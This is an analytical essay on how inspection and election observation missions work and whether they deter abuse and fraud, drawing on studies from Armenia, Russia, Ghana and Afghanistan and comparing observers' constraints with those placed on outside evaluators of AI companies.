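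The exclusion of lesser ill-treatment also limits what the study can show about prisons. Much of what the CPT finds there is overcrowding and neglect. In 2025 it saw four people in a six-square-metre cell, although it recommends at least four square metres per person. A scale that counts only torture would miss any effect the CPT's visits have on such conditions. But the CPT's experience with overcrowding is not encouraging. In November 2025 it went back to ministers in Ireland about recommendations it had made many years earlier, and some prisoners there were still sleeping on mattresses on the floor.

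*Evaluating national preventive mechanisms* (Carver and Handley 2020) criticises the UN human rights office for proposing to track how often governments respond to complaints of torture. Carver and Handley's earlier study had found that complaints bodies make no visible difference to the risk of torture, so a government could improve its figures without reducing torture. The same could happen with a count of visits or recommendations. There seems to be no independent replication of the earlier study, and one would be useful because the results depend so much on how researchers scored torture in each country.

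### Why it is hard to tell what visits achieve

A government that has decided to stop torture is more likely to admit inspectors. It may retrain the police and prosecute offenders at the same time. Torture will then fall after the visits begin, but it might have fallen without them. This is a serious problem for the 16-country study because torture declined in every country it covered, over three decades in which several dictatorships ended. Taking account of politics reduces the problem, but researchers can't easily measure how determined a government is to stop torture.

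Comparing European countries by the number of visits would produce the opposite error, making visits appear to cause abuse. The CPT goes where it expects trouble, so the countries it visits most tend to have the worst records. By the end of 2025 it had made 28 ad hoc visits to Türkiye and none to Finland or Iceland.

Visits also uncover hidden abuse, so when inspectors first enter a closed prison system, the number of known cases may rise sharply even if guards are behaving better. An index based on published reports would show this as conditions getting worse. Carver and Handley tried to correct for this by checking several sources, including interviews about earlier years. But they used similar methods to score torture and preventive measures, and a researcher who knew that a country had reformed its police might have been more willing to believe that torture had declined.

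Comparisons within one country avoid some of these difficulties. In Azerbaijan in 2022, the CPT found major improvements in both prisons it visited, compared with two years earlier, but virtually none in the police stations. The same committee had visited the prisons and the police stations under the same treaty, and the government had received recommendations about both. The police answered to the interior ministry, and the CPT blamed the lack of progress there on a lack of political will. Visits may have helped in the prisons, where somebody was ready to act on them, but they were not enough to change the police.

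The CPT has seen a broader change in when abuse happens. In many European countries, it now hears fewer allegations of violence during formal police interviews, and police in most of them no longer use ill-treatment to obtain confessions. It still hears allegations about the moment of arrest and about informal questioning. Officers may have moved the violence to times when no lawyer or camera is present, or reform may have worked better in the interview room than on the street. The CPT can't determine which, because it relies on detainees' accounts and has no count of unreported violence.

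In a fairer test, researchers would choose at random which police stations inspectors visit and compare them with the others, because inspectors otherwise go where they expect abuse. Researchers would still need a way to measure torture in the unvisited stations, perhaps by having doctors examine everyone released from both groups.

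## Election observation missions and how they reach a verdict

An election observation mission normally announces its findings within days of the vote, whereas a government can hold back a prison report for years. A mission's verdict can help a new president claim a mandate, or it can prompt protests. But the government holding the election chooses which missions to invite, and missions have often judged bad elections less harshly than the evidence justified.

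### From the invitation to the final report

A mission starts when the host government invites an organisation such as the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the European Union or the Carter Center, a non-profit that former US president Jimmy Carter founded. The invitation must arrive early enough for the mission to study the voter register and the campaign. The political scientist Judith Kelley (2012) writes in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that the Organization of American States (OAS) declined a 2004 invitation from Venezuela that arrived only two weeks before the vote.

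Many organisations then send a few people to assess what the mission will need. They meet officials, parties and journalists, work out where the election is most likely to go wrong, and recommend how many observers to send and for how long.

Long-term observers arrive weeks before polling day. They usually work in pairs, with each pair covering a region, and follow voter registration, rallies and complaints. Specialists in the capital study the election law and may measure how much airtime each candidate gets. Short-term observers come for a few days around the vote. The missions in Kelley's study averaged 80 observers on election day and 24 days in the country, though they varied a lot.

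On election day, a pair of observers might visit ten polling stations and fill in a form at each, recording details such as whether the ballot box was sealed and whether anyone told voters whom to choose. In the evening they watch the count at one station. Eighty observers working in pairs would visit about 400 stations, and Kenya had roughly 41,000 in 2017. If the mission picks its stations at random, 400 are enough to estimate how common a visible problem is, but if observers stay close to good roads and hotels, they learn little about remote districts.

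Some observers, usually from domestic groups, also run a parallel vote tabulation, or quick count, to check whether officials added up the votes honestly. They record the result at a random sample of polling stations, and statisticians use these figures to estimate the national result. If the stations are of similar size, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly 1.96 × s / √n, where n is the number of stations sampled and s is the standard deviation of a candidate's share across stations. With 1,000 stations and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the margin is about 1.2 points. If the estimate for a candidate is 48 percent and the election commission announces 54, chance can't plausibly explain the gap.

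In Panama in 1989, monitors and the Catholic Church organised a parallel count that helped discredit a fraudulent result, as Kelley recounts in *Election Monitoring*. However, this method starts from the count at the polling station, so if someone stuffed the ballot box earlier in the day, the sample will include the fraudulent votes.

The mission publishes a preliminary statement soon after the vote and a final report, with recommendations, weeks or months later. Most people hear only about the statement. Kelley found that organisations competed for attention and sometimes gave their verdict before officials had finished counting, so she suggested a fixed waiting period. Final reports averaged 39 pages and often came out too late to attract much notice. Some never came out. Missions that returned to a country for the next election often did not check whether the government had followed their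 earlier advice.

### The 2005 Declaration of Principles

More than twenty organisations worked out common rules in the *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* (2005), which the ACE Project, an online encyclopedia of elections, reproduces. Fifty-five organisations now endorse it. Under its terms, an organisation should not send a mission unless the host government guarantees:

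- unimpeded access to every stage of the election and to everyone involved, including parties that officials disqualified
- access to voting technology without any non-disclosure agreement
- no interference in the choice of observers and no attempt to limit their number
- freedom to publish findings without interference
- no reprisals against anyone who works for the mission or gives it information

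The missions also agree that they should take no money or logistical support from the government they are observing, and should disclose their funders if someone reasonably asks. Nobody with a political or economic conflict of interest may join a mission.

The terms AI evaluators work under would break several of these rules. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's embedded team and provides a workspace, and both OpenAI and Anthropic can redact what evaluators write. AI companies can justify some of these terms better than governments could, because an election commission has few trade secrets to protect.

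An organisation should also stay away if people would probably take its presence as approval of a clearly undemocratic election. If it goes anyway, it should say publicly that its presence does not imply approval. The OSCE stayed away from Russia's election in 2008 after the government obstructed its work. Kelley approved of that decision but saw a danger in making it a habit, because friendlier observers will probably take its place.

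The Declaration is voluntary, and endorsing it proves little about an organisation's competence. The ACE Project notes that new endorsers go through no vetting or trial period, and that nobody is responsible for checking the quality of their work. The Carter Center's discussion paper *Observing Electronic Voting* (2010) called the guidance on technology limited and set out to expand it. Observers can't watch a computer count votes the way they can watch a clerk count paper ballots, and the Declaration bars missions from certifying that a voting system is acceptable.

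### Why governments that cheat invite observers

In 1958 the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista asked the Organization of American States and the United Nations to observe an election, and both refused. By 2006, observers were attending more than 80 percent of the world's elections, including those of Vladimir Putin and Robert Mugabe. In *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (2011), the political scientist Susan Hyde tried to explain why leaders who planned to cheat had begun inviting observers.

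In her explanation, foreign governments and investors like to reward democracies with aid, trade or membership of international bodies, but they can't easily tell whether a leader in a new democracy means to hold an honest election. Any leader can promise one, so an honest leader needs to do something that would hurt a dishonest one more, such as inviting observers. Honest leaders lose little except some national pride at having foreigners judge their election. Cheats have to go to the trouble of subtler fraud, may lose some of the votes they meant to steal, and risk public condemnation.

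A simplified version of the argument uses four quantities. Let B be the reward for being thought democratic, c the loss of national pride from inviting observers, h the added difficulty of cheating in front of them, and p the chance that a cheating government gets a clean report anyway. An honest government gains by inviting observers if B is greater than c. A cheating government gains only if p × B is greater than c + h. If c is 1, h is 3 and p is one half, honest governments start inviting observers once B passes 1, and cheating governments do so once B passes 8.

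According to Hyde, the reward for inviting observers was small during the Cold War, when Western governments cared more about whether a leader opposed communism, but it grew sharply afterwards. Honest governments invited observers, and foreigners came to believe that all honest governments did, so a leader who refused looked like a cheat. Even leaders who planned to cheat therefore had a reason to invite observers and risk being caught. When Iran held a disputed election in 2009 without international observers, politicians abroad cited their absence as a reason to doubt the result.

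How strongly an invitation to observers suggests that a government is honest therefore depends on which other governments also invite them. Suppose 50 of 100 governments are honest, the other 50 plan to cheat, and observers never criticise an honest election.

| What governments and observers do | What outsiders know | Chance that the government is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody invites observers | No invitation | 50% |
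| Only the 50 honest governments invite | An invitation | 100% |
| All 50 honest governments and 40 cheats invite | An invitation | 56% |
| The same 90 invite | A refusal | 0% |
| The same 90 invite, and observers criticise 24 of the 40 cheats | A clean report | 76% |
| The same 90 invite, and observers criticise 4 of the 40 cheats | A clean report | 58% |
| All 100 governments invite | An invitation | 50% |

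An invitation to observers is no evidence of an honest election once every government sends one, and very little evidence once most governments that cheat do. A refusal can still be damning. Outsiders have to learn anything else from the observers' report, which helps only if the observers can find fraud and are willing to report it. Similarly, if all six AI companies that have promised to hire outside auditors do so, having an auditor will no longer set any of them apart.

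Inviting observers also does little for governments already known to be democratic or undemocratic. Nobody expected Belgium to prove its democracy this way, and observers would not have persuaded anyone that North Korea was democratic. Hyde adds that a government risks less by refusing observers if it has other ways to secure foreign support. Egypt refused them in 2005, when it was strategically important to the United States.

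Scholars disagree about how the custom of inviting election observers spread. Hyde reads Kelley's article *Assessing the Complex Evolution of Norms* as giving more credit to people who campaigned for it. Hyde objects that campaigners were scarce in the early years, when governments were asking for observers and international organisations were declining to send them. Both agree that people eventually took a government's refusal of observers as a sign of cheating.

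### How often missions go easy on a bad election

In *D-Minus Elections* (2009), Kelley found it puzzling that observers sometimes endorsed highly flawed elections, since they need a reputation for honesty. For her book *Monitoring Democracy*, she collected data on 1,324 national elections between 1975 and 2004, about a third of them with monitors. Her team read more than 40,000 pages from over 600 missions. Some organisations resisted, and a staff member at one told Kelley by phone that she was holding the report Kelley wanted but had orders to say it did not exist, according to Duke Today's *In Search of Free and Fair Elections* (2012).

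To find out which missions were too lenient, Kelley compared their verdicts with those of other missions and with the US State Department's annual human rights reports, which also cover elections without monitors. *Election quality and international observation 1975-2004* (Kelley and Kolev, 2010) describes the two resulting datasets. The State Department has its own political interests, so its reports are an imperfect standard, but they let her compare verdicts across countries.

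Kelley counted an organisation as high-quality if it criticised at least half of the elections that another mission or the State Department considered highly problematic. Only eight of about twenty organisations qualified, among them the Carter Center, the OSCE, the OAS and the European Parliament. She admitted that the threshold was arbitrary. It is also low, since an organisation could fail to criticise half of these elections and still qualify.

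She gave several reasons for this leniency, which the ACE Project summarises:

- Organisations with many undemocratic member states criticise such states less.
- Missions condemn blatant fraud on election day more readily than administrative tricks or abuses earlier in the campaign.
- Donor governments have interests in the country and control the mission's money.
- Observers want democracy to succeed, so they praise a bad election that was better than the last one.
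- They worry that harsh criticism will set off violence.

In Kenya in 1992, the International Republican Institute, a US organisation, followed a critical report with a statement that called the electoral process "a significant step" towards genuine democracy. According to Kelley, the institute wanted to release a quick count there in 2007 but ran into trouble with the US embassy, which disliked the results.

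Dodsworth found in *Double standards* that Western observers judged elections in sub-Saharan Africa by a different standard than elections elsewhere. Between 1991 and 2001, their readiness to reward progress explained part of the difference. From 2002 to 2012, fear of violence and a wish to protect relations with strategic partners discouraged observers from alleging fraud, but these motives did not explain the different treatment of Africa.

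Some of these motives are respectable. A mission that expects riots may be right to delay its statement until tensions ease. Changing the verdict is harder to justify, because voters and foreign governments will act on something the observers don't believe. Kelley found many lenient verdicts and no invented allegations of fraud, so she concluded that the harshest assessment of an election was usually the most credible.

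### Kenya in 2017

Kenyans voted on 8 August 2017, with President Uhuru Kenyatta facing Raila Odinga. Two days later, missions from the European Union, the African Union, the Carter Center and others issued preliminary statements that largely praised the voting and counting at polling stations but noted that officials were still adding up the results. The next day the election commission declared that Kenyatta had won with 54 percent. Odinga said hackers had altered the figures, and foreign observers urged him to take his complaint to court.

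He did, and on 1 September the Supreme Court annulled the election by four votes to two. The judges objected mainly to what had happened after the polling stations closed. The commission had declared a winner before it had received all the results forms from polling stations, and some of the forms it did have lacked security features. The judges also held it against the commission that it had not fully complied with the court's order to open its computer servers for inspection.

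The court annulled the vote because the commission had broken the law and could not show how it had reached its total. The ruling did not prove that Odinga had won. A quick count by a Kenyan observer group had also put Kenyatta at about 54 percent, so the announced total may have been close to the counts at the polling stations. Odinga boycotted the new election in October, and Kenyatta won it with 98 percent of the vote.

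The observers had described the polling stations fairly accurately. But they had mostly watched the voting, which went well, and had made their statements before the flawed tally was finished. Their warnings about the unfinished tally got much less attention than their praise. Unlike the observers, the judges could also demand evidence. When the commission withheld access to its servers, the court could treat this as a reason to annul the result, while a mission could only have reported it.

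### Bolivia in 2019

In Bolivia, observers may have made the opposite mistake. In the October 2019 election, President Evo Morales needed to lead Carlos Mesa by ten percentage points to avoid a second round. Officials stopped publishing the preliminary count on election night, with about 84 percent of the results in and Morales nearly eight points ahead. When they resumed almost a day later, his lead had passed ten. The OAS mission promptly expressed surprise at a "drastic and hard-to-explain" change in the trend. Protests spread, and on 10 November the OAS published the first findings of an audit, which reported serious irregularities. Morales resigned that day, after the head of the armed forces suggested he step down.

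The statistical question was whether honest counting could have produced the late jump. If remote rural areas report last and favour the president, his lead will grow as the count goes on. Nicolás Idrobo, Dorothy Kronick and Francisco Rodríguez later re-examined the figures and found that they could explain the trend without fraud. They traced one apparent break in the late vote to the OAS consultant's use of a statistical method unsuited to the data.

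The OAS stood by its audit, which also reported that officials had sent data through a hidden server and that one person had filled in several tally sheets at some polling places. The criticism of the statistics does not affect those findings. It does mean that the statistical claim was among the OAS's weakest, though it had the greatest effect in the first days, when it contributed to the protests.

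The Bolivian case is a reason not to apply Kelley's rule mechanically. Her data end in 2004, and the OAS was one of her eight high-quality organisations, yet outside researchers found the OAS's harsh early claim about Bolivia poorly supported. They could check the claim because the vote counts were public. Outsiders can't check METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic in the same way.

### Friendly and fake missions

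A government that fears criticism can invite several missions and quote the one it likes. After Zimbabwe's 2002 presidential election, Commonwealth observers strongly criticized the vote, while a group of West African states praised it.

European institutions reached opposite verdicts on Azerbaijan's October 2013 presidential election, in which Ilham Aliyev won a third term with about 85 percent of the vote. The OSCE's election office reported intimidation and restrictions on the campaign, and rated the count negatively in 58 percent of the polling stations where it observed counting. Delegations from the European Parliament and the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly jointly called the process around election day free, fair and transparent. The parliamentarians had come for a short visit, while the OSCE had watched the campaign for weeks. Kelley had also put the European Parliament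 in her high-quality group, so a monitor's good record doesn't guarantee a reliable verdict.

Other missions hardly try to find fraud. The OSCE's 42-page final report on Azerbaijan's 2020 parliamentary election found that restrictive laws and politics had prevented genuine competition. A ten-page report from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, called the same election competitive and free. *Zombies Ahead* (Sunn Bush, Cottiero and Prather, 2024) uses this case to introduce "low-quality monitors", its term for monitors that are neither willing nor able to report fraud. Many people call them zombie or shadow monitors.

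Three researchers gathered data on 141 monitoring bodies at national elections between 2000 and 2020. Low-quality monitors attended about 23 percent of the elections in 2000 and 39 percent in 2020. The number of elections with high-quality monitors stayed fairly stable, and by 2020 both kinds of monitor were attending about the same number.

Sunn Bush and colleagues found only limited evidence that the least democratic governments are likelier to invite these groups. International ties mattered more. Countries were likelier to host low-quality monitors if they were close to Russia, the main backer of such groups, or belonged to a regional organisation made up mostly of authoritarian states. Democratic South Africa and undemocratic Zimbabwe have both hosted observers from the Southern African Development Community. Although that body trains its observers, the researchers class it as low-quality,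 partly because its member states don't let it publish final reports.

Shadow monitoring missions weaken the signal Hyde described, because an incumbent who cheats can now invite observers with almost no risk of a bad report. Maria Debre and Lee Morgenbesser (2017) treated shadow monitoring as a way for autocrats to gain legitimacy. Sunn Bush and colleagues think it works mainly on people who know little about the election. A voter who hears one foreign group call the vote fair and another call it fraudulent may not know which to trust, and opposition parties then find it harder to rally people around the critical report. This is plausible, but the researchers leave measuring the effect on incumbents' survival to later work.

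Low-quality monitors appear to do little to improve elections. In Kelley's data for 1975 to 2004, 49 percent of elections with low-quality monitors were acceptable, compared with 48 percent of those with no monitors and 61 percent of those with high-quality monitors. High-quality monitors may simply have gone to elections that would have been better anyway, a problem that later experiments tried to solve.

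### The loss of American support

The better missions have lost money and political backing. In 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID, the US aid agency, which had paid for much of the work of the International Republican Institute and the National Democratic Institute, both on Kelley's high-quality list. That July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told US embassies to avoid commenting on the fairness of foreign elections unless the United States had a clear and compelling interest in doing so. The State Department also cut back its annual human rights reports, including their coverage of elections, so researchers can no longer use them as Kelley did to check whether missions were too lenient. In January 2026 the administration listed International IDEA, the intergovernmental body that had published Kelley's proposals for reform, among 66 organisations that the United States would leave.

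## Experiments on whether observers change conduct at the polls

Observers usually reduce cheating at the polling stations they watch. In Moscow in 2011, the ruling party's vote share was about 11 percentage points lower at stations with observers than at those without. But researchers in Ghana found that parties had moved some of the cheating to places nearby. There is much less evidence that officials behave better once the observers have gone. Governments that expect competent observers may also turn to methods that do more lasting damage.

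Most election observation missions can't measure their own effect. Donors spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on fair elections in developing countries, but *Improving Electoral Integrity with Information and Communications Technology* (Callen, Gibson and colleagues, 2015) reported that missions had not typically followed scientific designs and had shown no consistent effect on fraud. The best evidence comes from a few elections in which observers went to polling stations chosen at random, or nearly so.

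### Ten polling stations

Suppose a party plans to add 150 fake votes at each of five rough polling stations and 50 at each of five quiet ones. A mission sends observers to the rough stations because it expects trouble there, and their presence cuts the fake votes to 100 at each. The observers have prevented 250 fake votes, but the stations they watched still have twice as many as the others. Comparing the two groups would make observers seem to cause fraud, just as the CPT's visits can seem to cause abuse. If the observers had gone to the quiet stations instead, the comparison would have exaggerated how much fraud they prevented. Comparing AI companies that admit evaluators with companies that don't would have the same problem, since the more careful companies may be the first to invite them.

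Random assignment solves this problem if there are enough stations. Rough and quiet stations then end up in both groups in similar proportions, so each group would have averaged about 100 fake votes without observers. With only ten stations, an uneven split is quite likely, so researchers use hundreds.

But random assignment doesn't deal with displacement, the movement of misconduct to places nobody is watching. Suppose observers go to five of the ten stations at random and stop all the fraud there. The party now has 500 fake votes that it can't add where it planned.

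| What the party does | Fake votes per watched station | Fake votes per unwatched station | Gap | Fake votes prevented in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up the 500 votes | 0 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Moves half of them to unwatched stations | 0 | 150 | 150 | 250 |
| Moves all of them | 0 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Gives them up and also halves its fraud at unwatched stations, fearing a visit | 0 | 50 | 50 | 750 |

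The difference in conduct between watched and unwatched polling stations is largest when observers have achieved nothing and shrinks to its smallest when they have achieved the most, so a researcher can't tell from that difference alone how much the observers achieved.

To measure how much fraud a party moves to unwatched stations, researchers can leave some whole districts without observers, also at random. If stations in those districts average 100 fake votes and the unwatched stations in a watched district average 150, the party has moved about 50 to each unwatched station.

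### Armenia in 2003 and Indonesia in 2004

*The Observer Effect in International Politics* (Hyde, 2007) used a natural experiment, in which someone other than the researcher had assigned the observers in a way that happened to be close to random. In Armenia's presidential election of February 2003, the OSCE gave each observer team a list of polling stations to visit. The staff who wrote the lists wanted to cover the whole country without sending two teams to the same place, and they knew little about the stations beyond their locations.

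Observers had plenty of fraud to deter, including ballot-box stuffing, and most of it favoured the president, Robert Kocharian. Across 1,764 polling stations, he averaged 54.2 percent of the vote where no observers went and 5.9 points less where they did. The standard error was 1.0 point, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 8 points. In the runoff two weeks later, the gap was 2.0 points, with a standard error of 0.8.

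The observers may have forced the election into a runoff. Kocharian officially won 49.48 percent in the first round, just short of the half he needed to win outright. Observers visited about 42 percent of the stations, so a loss of 5.9 points at each would have lowered his national share by roughly 2.5 points. This assumes he didn't make up the lost votes at other stations. Hyde could not test this assumption because she had no districts without observers for comparison.

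The lists were not truly random either. Observers reached 70 percent of stations in the capital, Yerevan, but 26 percent in the northern region of Shirak, and President Kocharian may simply have been less popular in the capital. When Hyde allowed for whether a station was urban and whether it was near Nagorno-Karabakh, his home region, the gap shrank only slightly, to 5.5 points.

The *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* raises another objection, that the difference might be an indirect effect of the mission's presence and have nothing to do with fraud. For example, opposition supporters might feel safer voting when foreign observers are in the room.

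Something similar probably happened in Indonesia. For the presidential runoff of September 2004, Hyde worked with the Carter Center to choose villages and neighbourhoods by systematic sampling within the areas its teams would visit. She analysed 1,822 of them, in 20 areas. The teams reached only about 23 percent of the places on their lists because travel was difficult. The places they reached might have been unusual, perhaps because they were nearer a main road, so Hyde compared all the assigned places with all the unassigned ones, whether or not observers had visited them.

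President Megawati Sukarnoputri received 6.5 percent more votes in the places assigned to observers, with a standard error of 2.6. If the observers caused this, their effect in the places they visited must have been much larger. Hyde estimated it at about 32 percent, though the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 7 to 57 percent.

Nobody had expected observers to help the incumbent, and fraud doesn't seem to explain the result. Megawati lost badly, and her opponent did about equally well in both groups. Hyde's best explanation is that some officials were closing their stations early. Observers often mentioned that they might come back for the closing, so officials kept the station open, and Megawati's less enthusiastic supporters had time to arrive. Hyde came up with this explanation after seeing the result, so it remains a guess. If it is right, observers can make honest but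 careless officials follow the rules, and a change in a candidate's vote doesn't by itself prove that observers stopped any cheating, in Armenia or elsewhere.

### Moscow in 2011

In Russia's parliamentary election of 4 December 2011, the Russian organisation Citizen Observer sent more than 500 trained volunteers to polling stations in Moscow. FREE Policy Briefs' *Accountability in Russia* (2012) reports that the researchers selected every 25th station on each district's official list, which gave them 185, and found enough volunteers for 156 of these, out of 3,164 ordinary stations in the city. They kept the list secret from officials, and from the volunteers themselves, until the last possible moment, according to Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow* (2013). Officials who knew where observers were coming could have behaved well at those stations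 and cheated elsewhere.

The ruling party, United Russia, did 10.8 percentage points worse at the stations with observers, and turnout was 6.5 points lower. Ballot stuffing raises both figures, so observers who prevent it should lower both. Chance is not a plausible explanation. United Russia's share varied widely between stations, with clusters around 25 and 55 percent, but with 156 stations that variation would give a margin of error of only about three points.

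Displacement can't explain the gap either. The volunteers covered 5 percent of the stations, so even if officials had moved every deterred vote to the other 95 percent, United Russia's share there would have risen by only about half a point. For the same reason, the volunteers could have lowered the party's official citywide result by at most about half a point, so the trial was much better at measuring fraud than at preventing it.

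It probably understated the fraud as well, because the observers often failed to stop it. In *2011 Russian legislative elections* (2012), Zakharov, one of the researchers, reported a telephone survey of the volunteers. Of 430 who had been at their stations, 103 said they had been thrown out. At 38 of the 156 stations, no observer obtained the official record of the count.

At the 75 stations where observers reported no serious violation, results clustered around 25 percent for United Russia, against an official 46.5 percent citywide. The researchers offered the difference of 21 points as a less rigorous but more realistic estimate of the fraud. But these clean stations were not chosen at random. Officials who let observers work without interference may have been in neighbourhoods where the party was unpopular anyway. Still, an exit poll in Moscow had United Russia at 27.5 percent, much closer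 to the result at the clean stations than to the official one.

In a second trial on the same day, Buzin, Brondum and Robertson (*Election observer effects*, 2016) randomly assigned 768 observers to polling stations in 21 Russian cities. Unlike the Moscow trial, theirs found only small effects on turnout and on United Russia's vote. Officials in other cities may have cheated less than those in Moscow, ignored the observers, or altered the figures later. Even in Moscow, Zakharov found violations in 18 of 118 cases at the territorial commissions, which combine the stations' results. Observers who stay at the polling station can't prevent those violations. A researcher with only the Moscow trial would have badly overestimated what observers could do in the rest of the country.

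### Where the cheating went in Ghana

The best evidence on displacement comes from Ghana, beginning with voter registration in 2008. A party that wants to add fake votes needs names to attach them to. Zimmerman and Young point out in *Brief 16* that an inflated roll can let a party's supporters vote more than once. Ghana's electoral commission expected about 800,000 new voters in 2008 and registered nearly 2 million. Some were people who had lost their cards and signed up again by mistake. But nobody had to show identification, and both main parties drove supporters to registration centres in vans and buses.

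Ichino and Schündeln, in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, assigned observers in two stages. They sorted 39 constituencies into groups of three with similar results at the previous election, and chose one from each group to receive observers. Within those 13 constituencies, they picked about a quarter of the electoral areas, the small units that normally have one registration centre each. This gave 77 areas assigned an observer, 199 unassigned areas in the same constituencies, and 592 areas in constituencies with no observers in the study. The observers arrived unannounced and stayed for an hour or two on the first visit.

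An ordinary comparison would have found almost nothing. Registration grew 1.6 points less in areas with an observer, with a standard error of 1.1, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The picture changed when Ichino and Schündeln took account of how many observers were working nearby. They estimated three effects on registration growth, which averaged 25.7 percent over four years:

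- An observer in the area lowered it by 3.5 points (standard error 1.7).
- The presence of observers anywhere in the constituency lowered it by 4.1 points (standard error 2.4).
- Each observed area within five kilometres raised it by 2.7 points (standard error 0.8).

Adding these together predicts how each kind of area will differ from areas in constituencies that had no observers. The prediction includes a small further adjustment for observed areas that are close to each other.

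| Electoral area | Predicted difference in registration growth |
|---|---|
| Observer here, none within 5 km | 7.6 points lower |
| Observer here and in one area within 5 km | 5.9 points lower |
| No observer here or within 5 km, but some elsewhere in the constituency | 4.1 points lower |
| No observer here, one within 5 km | 1.4 points lower |

By the same arithmetic, an unobserved area with two observed neighbours would have grown slightly faster than if no observers had come to the constituency. The most likely explanation is that party agents who saw an observer drove their passengers to the next centre. The agents could phone each other, and the effect was stronger at shorter distances, which is consistent with their trying to save time and fuel.

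Observers could also have had an effect by making officials stricter. Later in the year, about 60 percent of officials in areas visited by observers said that staff had asked for identification, compared with 56 percent elsewhere. The difference is very small, although many respondents had not worked at registration themselves.

Ichino and Schündeln estimated that, overall, the 13 constituencies would have had 4,600 more registrations without the observers. Extending the scheme to the whole country would have meant about 87,000 fewer registrations, in a year when a margin of fewer than 50,000 votes decided the presidency. They warned that their constituencies were not typical and that parties might react differently if observers were everywhere.

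The net benefit depends heavily on the estimated fall in registration across the whole constituency, which is the least certain of the three estimates. Chance alone would produce an effect that large about 9 percent of the time. Without that fall, one nearby observer would have raised registration in an unobserved area by nearly as much as an observer on the spot lowered it.

### Ghana in 2012, and a switch to violence

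Four years later, a larger trial studied polling day itself. In *Ghana 2012*, Asunka, Brierley and colleagues recorded what happened at 2,310 polling stations in 60 constituencies. Some stations had an observer present all day. The researchers sampled 30 percent of the stations in each constituency and varied the density of observers by sending them to 30, 50 or 80 percent of the sampled stations, depending on the constituency.

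To test whether observers displace fraud to other polling stations, researchers could compare unwatched stations in heavily watched constituencies with unwatched stations in lightly watched ones. If parties move fraud to avoid observers, unwatched stations should have more of it in the heavily watched constituencies. Because every constituency had some observers, this comparison misses any displacement that even a few observers cause.

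In an early version of their paper, Asunka, Brierley and colleagues (2013) found that observers reduced the chance of overvoting, in which a station reports more votes than it has registered voters, by about 60 percent at the stations they watched. But fraud was 75 percent more likely at unwatched stations close to watched ones than at unwatched stations with no observers nearby.

Accounts of how observer density affected displacement don't quite agree. An early abstract quoted by the economist Chris Blattman reports that displacement shrank as observers covered more of a constituency, and disappeared at the highest density. EGAP's *Brief 11* instead describes a modest 13 percent increase in overvoting even in districts with many observers, and argues that parties had few unwatched stations left there. That explanation seems doubtful, because observers at the highest density covered 80 percent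 of the sampled stations, and the sample was 30 percent of a constituency's stations, so only 24 percent were watched. Parties could still have moved fraud to stations outside the study, where the researchers may not have seen it.

EGAP concluded that the observers reduced fraud overall. In districts where the two main parties competed closely, fraud fell even at stations without observers, but it rose a lot at such stations in each party's strongholds. A party that dominates a district probably has loyal people at most of its polling stations and few rivals there to object, so it can easily move fraud to stations without observers.

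The final article, *Electoral Fraud or Violence* (Asunka, Brierley and colleagues, 2017), reported that observers reduced both fraud and violence at the stations they watched. Activists moved fraud to unwatched stations in areas that one party dominated, but in competitive areas they moved violence, which takes less local organisation than fraud. A mission that counted only suspicious ballots would have judged the competitive districts a success and missed the increase in intimidation at unwatched stations nearby.

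### Photographed results in Afghanistan

In Afghanistan's parliamentary election of September 2010, officials counted votes at each polling centre, posted the results outside, and sent copies to a provincial office that added up the votes. Voters in each province chose among dozens or hundreds of candidates for several seats, so changing a few figures could put someone in parliament.

Callen and Long (2015), in *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud*, photographed the posted forms and compared them with the official results about a month later. Without tampering, the two would have matched, but they differed at 78 percent of the polling places the researchers could check.

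They also tested whether a warning would prevent this. On election day, their staff delivered letters warning the managers of 238 polling centres, chosen at random from 471, that someone would photograph the form the next morning. Staff also tried to photograph the forms at the other 233 centres, but without a warning. The trial therefore tested whether people behave better when they expect someone to check their figures, even if no observer is present.

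Candidates' representatives stole or damaged election materials at 8.1 percent of centres that received a letter, compared with 18.9 percent of centres that did not. Politically powerful candidates received about 15 votes per polling location with a letter, compared with about 21 without one.

The direct measure of tampering was harder to interpret because many forms were never posted. At centres with a letter, staff found 20 percent of the forms they should have found, compared with 15 percent at the others. The extra forms might have come from unusually honest officials, which would make the letter look more effective than it was.

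To deal with this, Callen and Long discarded the surplus forms from the letter group in two ways. Dropping the forms with the smallest changes gave the lowest estimate of the letter's effect, and dropping those with the largest changes gave the highest. For candidates connected to the provincial official who added up the votes, the letter prevented between 9.4 and 17.2 altered votes per polling location. The range is wide, but even the low end is a substantial reduction.

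Fraud does not seem to have moved to nearby centres in Afghanistan, although parties moved it in Ghana. Having another centre with a letter within a kilometre was associated with a further reduction of about seven votes, so deterrence apparently spread. One reason may be that only the researchers knew which centres they had left out. Party agents in Ghana could see where the observer was and go elsewhere, but a corrupt Afghan official who had heard about the letters could not be sure that any centre's figures were safe to change.

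These centres were in provincial capitals and had the best security ratings, because the researchers had to keep their staff safe. The results may therefore not apply to the places where fraud was worst. According to a Slate article that The American Prospect quoted, determined candidates also turned to other forms of cheating.

The method worked at least partly in Uganda's 2011 election, where Callen and colleagues later tried similar letters. More managers posted their results as the law required, and the forms contained fewer of the digit patterns that suggest invented numbers. The president's share of the vote fell only in some versions of the analysis. J-PAL's *Election Fraud and Government Legitimacy in Afghanistan* says photographs are likely to be cheaper and easier to use widely than ordinary observation, because so many people now carry a camera phone.

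### When good observers make governments worse

Armenia's government changed its tactics after the OSCE condemned the 2003 election. Kocharian and his allies then relied on biased media coverage and pressed government employees to campaign for them, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers?*. Their side won the 2007 parliamentary election, which the observers judged acceptable.

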